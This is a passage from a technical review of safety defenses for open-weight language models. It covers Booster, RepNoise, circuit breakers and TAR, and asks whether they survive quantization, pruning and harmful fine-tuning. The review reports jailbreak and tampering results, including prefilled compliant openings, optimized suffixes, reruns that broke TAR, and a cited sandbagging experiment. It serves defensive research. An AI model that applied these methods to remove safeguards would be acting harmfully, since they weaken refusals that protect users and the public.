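As with Vaccine, a smaller gradient limits the first-order effect of any perturbation, including a rounding error. In Booster, the gradient is that of the harmful loss h, so to first order no perturbation d can lower h by more than ‖∇h‖ · ‖d‖. Booster might therefore reduce changes in compliance like those Kaya found after 4-bit rounding.

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) interpret Booster's update as a search for a flat region. They define the sharpness of the harmful loss h as its largest fall within a fixed distance of the weights. Approximating that fall with a single gradient step gives Booster's formula. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes a penalty on the gradient's length as a known way to reach flat minima.

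This flatness may not protect a compressed model. The research on flat minima concerns the loss that training minimizes, whereas Booster flattens the harmful loss at a point where the model is supposed to refuse. The loss on safe answers could still curve sharply there.

The other reason is that Booster computes the harmful gradient only for the LoRA weights. Small changes to a rank-32 LoRA, the size Huang and colleagues used, can move a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in about 1.6% of the possible directions, so a small LoRA gradient doesn't guarantee a small gradient over the full matrix. Quantization perturbs the matrix in all directions.

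A defense trained with LoRA may also protect against fine-tuning of all the weights, although the mathematics does not guarantee this. Nguyen and colleagues developed a related defense, BECON, that combines a term much like Booster's with two others that make the harmful loss more unevenly curved. They also trained it with LoRA, yet its harmful score stayed between 0.7% and 5.9% when they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmful examples. They did not run that attack on Booster or on an ordinary model, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the defense.

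The closest result to a rounding test is the VISAGE score, which measures the average safety margin under random weight changes. Nguyen and colleagues report 18.75 for Booster and 31.81 for BECON, where higher is safer, so two defenses that both resist harmful fine-tuning can differ substantially under random perturbations. Nguyen and colleagues give no score for ordinary safety training, so it is unclear whether Booster improves the margin at all. Random noise also lacks the particular pattern of rounding error, and that pattern mattered in Kaya's experiments.

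Research that combines harmful fine-tuning with compression has so far not tested Booster. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair fine-tuned models, but it doesn't include Booster among the defenses it compares, and it leaves the competing models unquantized.

On this evidence, rounding to 4 bits should weaken a Booster model's refusals about as much as an ordinary model's, or slightly less on plain harmful questions. The Booster model may do worse when an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful reply. Booster left the average loss on harmful answers barely higher than it was before safety training, which suggests that the model learned to begin with a refusal but can still easily continue a harmful answer. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding increased such continuations in one ordinary model, so a test of Booster should include them.

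### Combining Booster with Vaccine

Vaccine changes how the model trains on safe answers, and Booster adds a loss term for harmful ones, so a developer can use both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues tried this with only 500 safe answers for training. Averaged over five fine-tuning dataset sizes, the harmful score was 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for the combination.

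Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested a similar hybrid on Llama-2-7B. They asked each defended model ten harmful questions before and after fine-tuning it on 500 harmful examples, with no ordinary data mixed in. The moderation score below is the average of each reply's highest harm rating, from 0 to 1, from OpenAI's moderation service.

| Defense | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moderation score after |
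|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Hybrid | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

Which defense looks best depends on the measure. The hybrid refused least often, but its replies received the lowest harm ratings. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's shifts mainly make the content of replies less harmful, while Booster's term mainly preserves explicit refusals. A third measure, the number of words associated with harm, fell after the attack for Booster and the hybrid. This drop is an artifact, because refusals often contain words such as "harmful" and "illegal", so the count falls when the refusals disappear.

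With only ten questions, the differences in refusals are too small to interpret. The Booster model refused five questions and the Vaccine model refused three (p ≈ 0.65, Fisher's exact test). When Akram and colleagues trained the same hybrid a second time, it refused four questions instead of two.

Another problem is that they ran Booster with λ = 0.001, which is 5,000 times smaller than the original default of 5. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even λ = 0.1 lowered the harmful score only from 27.0% to 25.6%, while λ = 5 lowered it to 8.3%. The training setups differ, but the model labeled Booster here may have behaved much like one with ordinary safety training. The study has no undefended model to compare it with.

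### Equal safety at release

All three of Akram and colleagues' defenses looked perfect before the attack, so the initial test could not have revealed any difference in robustness. Huang and colleagues' results for Gemma2-9B show the same problem with 1,000 prompts and much larger differences:

| Safety training | Harmful score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
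| Ordinary | 1.5% | 64.3% |
| Representation noising | 0.9% | 63.6% |
| Vaccine | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Booster | 0.7% | 11.2% |

Vaccine and Booster differ by a tenth of a point at release and by 34 points after the attack. Compression could separate models in the same way, so a low harmful score at full precision doesn't show that the 4-bit copy will be safe. The order in the last column might also change after quantization, so each defended model needs to be measured at the precision people will use.

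## Representation noising and circuit breakers: disrupting harmful internal states

Representation noising (RepNoise) and circuit breakers both change a model's hidden activations on harmful text, which makes it harder for the model to produce a useful harmful answer. RepNoise is a defense against harmful fine-tuning, whereas circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreak prompts. Even so, circuit breakers are more likely to keep a compressed model safe, because they can interrupt a harmful answer after the model has failed to refuse. This is an inference from how they work, since neither method seems to have a published safety test on a quantized or pruned model.

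### The three terms of representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful answers without removing what the model needs to produce them. Their training data pairs each harmful question with one harmful answer and one safe answer. Training minimizes

f(w) + α N(w) − β log H(w).

As before, f is the loss on safe answers, and minimizing it keeps the model fluent and willing to refuse.

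H is the loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases H, which makes those answers less probable. Rosati and colleagues compute this loss at every layer and average the results. At each layer, they feed the activations directly into the model's final step, which turns them into token probabilities. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating the total loss. Its gradient is ∇H/H, so training pushes H up less strongly as H grows.

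N measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random noise. At each layer, the software takes a batch of activations a, draws random vectors n from a normal distribution, and computes

N = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 × mean k(a, n).

The function k is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. N is zero when the activations and the noise have the same distribution. The calculation excludes the question itself, because refusing a question still requires understanding it.

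The main experiments set the two coefficients, α and β, to 1 and 0.001. The paper's equation and its algorithm assign these coefficients to the terms in opposite order, so it is unclear which term is weighted by 0.001.

Rosati and colleagues justify N with information theory. If the activations were pure noise whatever the input, they would carry no information about it, and an attacker would have to rebuild that information. But N compares whole batches, and a batch can look like noise even when each input can still be recovered from its activation. For example, if the inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution and the network copies them, the activations match the noise perfectly while preserving all the information in the input.

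### Strong results from a fragile defense

To test RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at several learning rates. The scores below, which range from 0 to 1, are the average probability of harm that a classifier assigned to the model's answers.

| Defense | Before the attack | 1,000 examples, low rate | 10,000 examples, low rate | 1,000 examples, high rate | 10,000 examples, high rate |
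|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 10) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. But it became more cautious, and its rate of full compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 88% to 71%.

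For this table, the defender trained on the same harmful examples as the attacker. The defense worked about as well when the two used different examples from the same dataset, but much less well when the attacker used a different dataset. After fine-tuning on 100 examples built from HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, the defended model scored 0.74, compared with 0.06 after 100 examples from the original dataset. When Rosati and colleagues extended the defense with 230 other HEX-PHI examples, the score after the same HEX-PHI attack fell to 0.01.

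Small changes in the defender's own training can also ruin the defense:

| Defense training | Score after 10,000 examples at the high rate |
|---|---|
| As in the main results | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes over the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

Elsewhere, the paper describes the seed-17 model as resisting even longer attacks, which contradicts the last row. The attacker's learning rate also matters. Raising it to 3 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times the high rate in the first table, brought the score back to 0.74.

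RepNoise also seems to need a model that already refuses well. On the plain Llama-2-7b, which has no safety training, it lowered the initial score from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning then raised the score to between 0.63 and 0.73. This may help explain why RepNoise did so little in the Booster experiments, which also started from a plain Llama 2 model.

Scores vary so much between seeds that it is hard to tell what each term contributes. Removing N raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.71, but changing the seed did the same. The evidence for the ascent term is better, because without it even the weakest attack gave a score of 0.77, worse than the undefended model's 0.47.

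Li and colleagues describe RepNoise as eliminating the information that harmful tasks require. Rosati and colleagues tested a similar claim by training a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful. On the RepNoise model used for the main results, the classifier was only 0.003 less accurate than on the original model (p = 0.065). A version with a different coefficient removed more of this information but resisted fine-tuning much less, scoring 0.65 after the strongest attack. So erasing the information that marks a text as harmful can't be what makes RepNoise work. The classifier doesn't measure the information needed to write a harmful answer, which may be different.

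### How circuit breakers reroute hidden states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use two copies of a model. One stays frozen, and the other has a trainable LoRA adapter. Let r be the frozen copy's hidden state on some text and r′ the trained copy's state on the same text. The training loss, which they call representation rerouting, is

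- max(0, cos(r, r′)) on harmful text, and
- ‖r − r′‖ on ordinary text.

Suppose r is (3, 4). On harmful text, leaving r unchanged gives a cosine of 1 and the largest possible loss. Rotating it to (−4, 3) gives a cosine of 0 and no loss. Changing it to (−40, 30) gives the same result, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. On ordinary text, any change to r increases the loss. For example, a shift from (3, 4) to (3, 5) gives a loss of 1.

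At step t of T, the loss that disrupts harmful states has weight α(1 − t/2T), and the loss that protects ordinary states has weight αt/2T. With α = 10, the value for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the weights start at 10 and 0 and both end at 5, so training starts with disruption alone and gradually adds protection. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-center GPU. The adapter covers every linear layer in transformer layers 0 to 20, but the loss is computed only from the states in layers 10 and 20.

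A model that refuses well rarely enters the states that Zou and colleagues want to disrupt. For such models, they delete the harmful request from the training text and keep the harmful answer, which puts the model in the position of having already complied. The ordinary text includes everyday conversations and, for Llama 3, extra refusals. (RMU, an unlearning method, pushes hidden states toward one fixed random direction instead.)

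Zou and colleagues tested the result on HarmBench, both without an attack and with nine kinds of prompt and activation attacks. These are some of the ASRs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimized suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Opening of a compliant reply supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input vectors optimized directly | 80.4% | 9.6% |
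| Activations pushed toward compliance | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests, including no attack | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Benchmark scores hardly changed, though the share of ordinary requests that the model refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, then reached an attack success rate of 100% by making a few changes to the attack on input vectors. The harmful ability is evidently still in the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found the same for a harmless ability. It applied circuit breaking to a model that performed well on a test only when given a password. This defeated several attempts to recover the ability without the password, including fine-tuning. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's best level, and removing the adapter restored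 the earlier behavior.

Zou and colleagues did not test their own models against fine-tuning attacks, although later tampering studies did. RepNoise, by contrast, resisted fine-tuning in its main tests but gave little protection against jailbreaks. Optimized suffixes succeeded on 5% of 64 prompts with RepNoise and 11% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Robustness to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to another, so it may not carry over to compression either.

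### Does a large displacement survive rounding?

An ordinary refusal can depend on a small difference in probability between two opening words. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of starting its reply with "I" (as in "I can't") and a 45% chance of starting with "Sure". The log-probabilities differ by only 0.2, so a rounding error that shifts them by more than that toward "Sure" turns the refusal into compliance.

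Circuit breakers rotate a hidden state by about 90 degrees, and rounding is very unlikely to turn it back. If rounding added an error a tenth as long as the rerouted state, and the whole error pointed along the original direction, the cosine similarity with the original state would rise from 0 to only about 0.1. A random error of the same size, spread over the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3-8B state, would typically change the similarity by 0.1/√4096, or about 0.0016.

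However, the adapter first has to respond to the harmful text, and rounding also disturbs the weights that produce this response. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 a harmful opening and found that its internal states began to change direction at layer 10, before the model had generated any text. For another prompt, on Mistral-7B, the states changed direction only after the model had started writing. Some jailbreaks presumably just barely trigger the rerouting, and for those the margin may be as narrow as in an ordinary refusal.

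Still, circuit breakers give the model a second line of defense. Kaya found that after 4-bit rounding, one ordinary model more often continued a harmful answer when given its opening. A model with circuit breakers should break down on many of those answers. At full precision, it completed only 3.3% of the harmful answers started for it, compared with 84.9% for the original model. It should therefore lose less safety at 4 bits than the same model without circuit breakers, and the gap should be widest when the model is given a harmful opening. Of the defenses discussed so far, circuit breakers have the strongest case for helping under compression.

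The case for RepNoise is similar but weaker. It lowers the probability of harmful answers at every layer, whereas Booster left them fairly probable. If rounding damages the first words of a refusal, a RepNoise model should therefore be less likely than a Booster model to continue with a harmful answer. Giving the model the opening of a harmful answer would test whether this is true even at full precision, but Rosati and colleagues don't report such a test.

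RepNoise uses noise only as the target for the activations on harmful text, and does not simulate rounding of the weights. *Training with Quantization Noise for Extreme Model Compression* (2020) describes a different method, which applies rounding-like noise to the weights during training so that the model learns to work despite it.

Zou and colleagues noticed that the states circuit breakers reroute often become much longer vectors. Some activation quantizers use ordinary text to fix the allowed range in advance, then cut off values outside it. This would distort a rerouted state further, but it probably wouldn't restore the original direction.

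### Could rounding erase a low-rank edit?

Hugging Face's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* page lists the published circuit-breaker model as a single set of 8.03 billion 16-bit weights, which implies that its developers merged the adapter into the model. Each edited matrix is then W + BA, where W is the original matrix and BA is the product of the adapter's two thin matrices. A quantizer therefore rounds the entries of this sum, not those of W and BA separately.

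The individual changes in BA may be much smaller than a quantization step Δ, but they form a coordinated pattern, and rounding errors mostly don't. For example, a rank-one edit to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs might change every weight by Δ/10, up or down. If the input is made of +1s and −1s that match the pattern exactly, the contributions add up and the edit moves each output by 4,096 × Δ/10, or about 410Δ.

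Rounding errors lie between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a typical size of 0.29Δ. If they are independent of the input, they largely cancel, and their sum is typically 0.29Δ × √4096, or about 18Δ. The edit's effect is therefore about 22 times larger than the error, even though each change is smaller than a typical rounding error. The changes would have to shrink to about Δ/220 for the error to match their combined effect.

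For an input unrelated to the pattern, the edit moves each output by only about 6Δ, which is less than the rounding error. A good circuit breaker should behave roughly this way, with a large effect on harmful text and almost none on other text. Real edits are less simple than this one. File names for another group's circuit-breaker checkpoints on Hugging Face suggest that its adapters have rank 16, and harmful text will only partly match their patterns.

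The behavior may be lost even if the edit survives compression on average, as Masud and Shefa's panda experiment showed. Circuit breakers have an advantage here because they change the model's internal states much more than a mild preference for an animal does, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that change remains after compression.

Rounding could erase the edit completely if the original weights already lay on the quantization grid, as DeepSeek-V3's did. This shouldn't affect the published model, because Meta released Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16-bit weights.

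A developer could also avoid the problem by leaving the adapter unmerged at 16 bits and quantizing only the rest of the model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 adapter adds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8%. But anyone who downloads the model can delete the adapter, and in the password experiment deleting it undid the rerouting.

If rounding erased circuit breakers, a tester would quickly see the attack success rate on supplied openings climb back toward 84.9%. The tester might not notice if rounding erased RepNoise, because the original and defended models both had a harmfulness score of 0.05 before any attack. A quantized copy could therefore lose all its resistance to fine-tuning and still refuse normally.

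### Pruning with ordinary calibration text

Pruning is a greater threat to both methods, mainly because of the text that pruning tools use to decide which weights matter. Consider two weights that compete for one place under Wanda, whose score is a weight's size times its input norm:

| | Size | Input norm, ordinary text | Score, ordinary text | Input norm, harmful answers | Score, harmful answers |
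|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Weight 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 |

With ordinary calibration text, Wanda removes weight 1, although it matters ten times as much as weight 2 on harmful answers.

Circuit breakers are especially vulnerable to this because their training loss penalizes any change to the hidden states on ordinary text. The better the training works, the less effect the edit has on the text that people normally use for calibration. GPTQ has the same problem, since its calibration error doesn't increase if damage to the edit shows up only on harmful answers. Plain rounding uses no calibration text, so it may be safer for circuit breakers than a more sophisticated method, even if it does more harm to general ability.

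Pruning half of the weights does not necessarily destroy a low-rank edit, since the edit is spread over the whole matrix. In the toy layer, half of the edit's effect survives if the pruned weights are random relative to the edit's pattern, but that may not be enough. Suppose the full edit replaces a state r with a perpendicular state s of the same length. At half strength, the result is (r + s)/2, which lies at 45 degrees to r and has a cosine of 0.71 with it. The state has moved halfway back to the original one, which leads to harmful answers. If s is three times as long as r, the angle is 72 degrees, so the growth in length that Zou and colleagues observed may offer some protection. These calculations leave out the damage that pruning does to the original weights.

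Better calibration text might help, as refusals did for ordinary models in Chhabra and Khalili's tests. Refusals may be the wrong choice for circuit breakers, because the training for Llama 3 also keeps the model's internal states on refusals unchanged. Preserving the edit would probably require harmful answers in the calibration set.

RepNoise's resistance to harmful fine-tuning depends mainly on its changes to the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first ten layers during defense training, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 after even the weakest attack, compared with 0.08 when they trained all the layers. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. Pruning that damages the early-layer changes would therefore probably remove much of the resistance.

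### Two halves of the missing experiment

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing circuit breakers under quantization in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They made small random changes to harmful prompts, such as deleting a few letters or adding a string of random characters, and tried 25 versions of each of the 450 prompts in SORRY-Bench. They counted an attack as successful if the share of compliant replies passed a threshold, which they set between 0 and 8% using human labels.

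They applied these attacks to quantized models and to models with circuit breakers, but never quantized a model with circuit breakers. The last column averages six kinds of random change.

| Model | Success, unchanged prompt | Success, 25 random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 16-bit | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| W8A8 | 21.6% | 30.6% |
| W4A16 | 24.7% | 41.0% |
| 16-bit with circuit breakers | 9.4% | 14.3% |
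| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 16-bit | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| W8A8 | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| W4A16 | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| 16-bit with circuit breakers | 13.5% | 28.4% |

Rounding Llama 3 to 4 bits raises attack success by only 1.1 points with unchanged prompts, but by 10.5 points with 25 random versions of each prompt. Repeated attempts can evidently expose a weakness that a single attempt misses. The 4-bit format used here is rather coarse, with one scale for each output channel instead of one for each small group of weights, so common formats may do less damage.

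These figures allow a rough estimate for the missing combination, the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers after 4-bit rounding. If rounding added the same 10.5 points, the attack success rate would rise from 14.3% to about 25%. If rounding multiplied the odds of success by the same factor as in the original model, the rate would rise to about 21%. A measured rate well below 21% would be good evidence that circuit breakers reduce the safety loss from quantization. A rate above 25% would suggest that rounding damages the circuit breakers themselves.

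Anyone could run this test now, because compressed copies of the model already exist. Erkhov's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* page offers versions from 2 to 8 bits, and Featherless' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* (2024) page lists an FP8 version. Neither page shows a safety test, and a limited search found no tests of compressed circuit-breaker models elsewhere. The search did not cover quantized copies of RepNoise models.

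Testers would also need to check that the compressed model still answers harmless prompts coherently, and compare it with a copy of the original Llama 3 model in the same format. When circuit breakers work, the model often responds to a harmful prompt with gibberish, but so does a model badly damaged by aggressive rounding. Vega and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with Qwen2-7B, which seemed to become much safer at 4 bits (46.7% to 21.6% on unchanged prompts) but gave poorer replies in general.

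## Tamper-resistant training and defenses that slow relearning

Booster simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates 64 steps. TAR did well in most of its developers' tests, but other researchers broke it with small changes to the same attacks. The evidence on compression is indirect. TAR trains against weight changes that may be almost as large as rounding errors, which is encouraging for quantization, but it may also work partly by making the model unstable. Some other defenses slow fine-tuning by raising curvature, which could make rounding more harmful but doesn't always.

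### How TAR simulates an attacker

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard. For refusal, this is ordinary safety training. But Tamirisa and colleagues focused on a form of unlearning that removes expert knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The initial safeguard in this case pushes the model's hidden states on text about these topics toward random vectors.

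Training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights w and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This moves it to w + d.
2. Compute a safety loss T on the attacked copy, and its gradient at w + d.
3. Compute the gradient of a second loss, R, on ordinary text at the original weights w.
4. Discard the copy and update w with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The objective is therefore to minimize

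λ₁ · E[T(w + d)] + λ₂ · R(w),

where E is the average over simulated attacks. R preserves ability. It adds the usual loss for predicting ordinary text to the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those it had before this training began.

An exact gradient must account for how d depends on w through all 64 steps. TAR avoids this by treating d as a constant. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the simulated attack moves it to 0.56, and T has a slope of 3 at 0.56. If the learning rate is 0.01 and we ignore R, TAR moves the original weight from 0.50 to 0.47.

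The choice of T matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results from maximizing the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text than from maximizing the attacker's loss. Maximizing entropy makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next word, and it eventually kept the attacker from making progress at any of the 64 steps. When they maximized the attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell again. For refusal, they used a preference-training loss instead.

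### Results in the original tests

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing gives 25% accuracy. They attacked each model with 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning and averaged the results. The table includes the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | General knowledge, undefended and TAR |
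|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

On average, RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept most of its effect but lowered general-knowledge scores by about 11 points. TAR still clearly failed against some attacks. In biosecurity, four of the 26 attacks raised its accuracy to between 60% and 68%, close to the undefended model's, while 18 left it at 30% or below.

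The results were much weaker for the version of TAR most relevant to refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, its average ASR on HarmBench was 63.9% (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model and 84.8% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers. RepNoise, tested on Llama 2, reached 74.5%. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

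Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues also reduced their claims between versions of their paper. The 2024 abstract claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and the paper reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and the standard attack has 500. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best defenses withstand several hundred.

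### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the released TAR and RepNoise models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR's biosecurity model five times each, using the developers' code and different random seeds. In the TAR paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, every attack raised accuracy above 60% in its best run.

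RepNoise had the same problem. The original code presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs at the two higher learning rates produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one. Fine-tuning with a widely used training program broke the defense more consistently than fine-tuning with the developers' own program.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks on TAR fail. In the first few steps of these attacks, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients change the weights too much, damaging the model before it can relearn anything. When they made the early steps smaller, the jump largely disappeared and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR's protection may therefore depend on an instability that an attacker can avoid.

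The knowledge also appears to remain in the model. Fine-tuning TAR on text that was supposed to contain none of the hazardous material largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. An earlier TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning when the testers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies. The later model fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model had refused, so training a model to lose knowledge can weaken its refusals even before compression.

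Both defenses were designed to resist only fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues point out that people with the weights can also prune them, and that earlier researchers had removed refusals by pruning.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues included TAR and circuit breakers in TamperBench, their comparison of 21 models. Of its nine attacks, six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one optimizes the model's input vectors. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved enough of the model's general knowledge. Tuning the input-vector attack would have taken too much compute, so they ran it with fixed settings.

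The defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct include ones trained with CRL, ReFAT and LAT. CRL extends circuit breakers by grouping the hidden states of harmful prompts together, ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training, and LAT trains the model under adversarial shifts in its activations.

| Version | Worst-case harmfulness | Refusal rate after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 10% |
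| TAR | 0.76 | 38% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 9–13% |
| Circuit breakers, ReFAT and LAT | above 0.74 | 9–13% |

TAR was the only defense that clearly preserved some refusals, but it lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test to 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of the loss came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24%. Because the attacker only had to preserve 90% of that low score, the attacked TAR model was also much less capable than the others.

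Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses from scratch on three models. With Booster, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two chat models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine reduced the two Llama models' general knowledge scores to below 10%.

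The defenses did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither helped much against the full attack, after which harmfulness was still at least 0.82.

None of TamperBench's nine attacks quantizes or prunes the model, and the results are a poor guide to how compression would affect safety. Each worst-case score comes from a search for the most harmful settings, whereas most people who compress a model aren't trying to remove its refusals. A defense could therefore fail every test and still reduce the safety loss from 4-bit quantization. The benchmark's software accepts new attacks, so its developers could add quantized copies of the defended models fairly easily.

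Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards built against fine-tuning also failed against simpler changes that require no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

### Removing knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning

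In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that removing information from a model does not guarantee that relearning it will be slow. One of their examples is a model with a single weight a that predicts aX, where the input X is +1 or −1 and the correct answer is X. At a = 0 the model always predicts 0, so its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves a to 1, where every prediction is correct.

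In another of their examples, a one-weight model trains first on a harmful example labeled +1 or −1, then on many safe examples labeled 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the harmful example moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 or −0.1. Fifty safe examples shrink its magnitude to about 0.0005, but its sign still reveals the harmful label. If this weight shared a quantization grid with larger weights, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.02 would erase the label. An attacker would hardly notice, since the loss at the start of relearning would rise only from 0.4995 to 0.5. Quantization can therefore remove information without making the model meaningfully harder to retrain.

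### Slowing relearning with curvature

The speed of relearning depends on the shape of the attacker's loss. Near a minimum, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance in a direction of curvature λ by

1 − ηλ

at each step. If ηλ is greater than 2, the distance grows instead of shrinking. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate for the whole model.

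Suppose the attacker's loss has two directions, both with curvature 1. With a learning rate of η = 1, the attacker reaches the minimum in one step. If a defender raises the first curvature to 1,000, η has to stay below 0.002. At η = 0.001, the distance in the second direction shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so halving it takes 693 steps, even though the curvature in that direction hasn't changed.

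A defense can slow relearning without changing any of the model's answers. Rosati and colleagues cite two of their own 2026 papers on such methods, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The guarantees in these papers hold only under particular assumptions about the attack.

For example, suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) both give 1. If the loss is half the squared error of the product, its largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². This is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the highest stable learning rate is about 32 times lower for the second pair. Attention layers can be rescaled in the same way because they multiply the outputs of the query and key matrices. Multiplying one matrix by a number and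 dividing the other by it leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The developers had filtered hazardous biology text out of only one version's pretraining data. In relearning tests on WMDP's biosecurity questions, the unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60% training accuracy, and the filtered model took 150. Rescaling the unfiltered model's attention weights raised its median to 225, which made it seem more resistant than the filtered model, although it had lost no knowledge.

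Rescaling the weights can also speed up relearning. A different scaling factor let the filtered model nearly match the unfiltered one after 293 updates. In a much smaller model that had unlearned a task, rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, though this was a single run. Anyone with the weights can rescale them in seconds, without data or training, so a defender can't rely on this kind of slowdown alone. The experiments on the large models used plain gradient descent with three random seeds, and results may differ with other training methods.

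### Does higher curvature make rounding worse?

A defense that raises curvature should make a model more fragile when its weights are rounded, judging by the second-order term ½dᵀHd in the earlier approximation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that sharper models lost more from quantization. If this held for every defense of this kind, making a model more resistant to fine-tuning would make it less resistant to compression.

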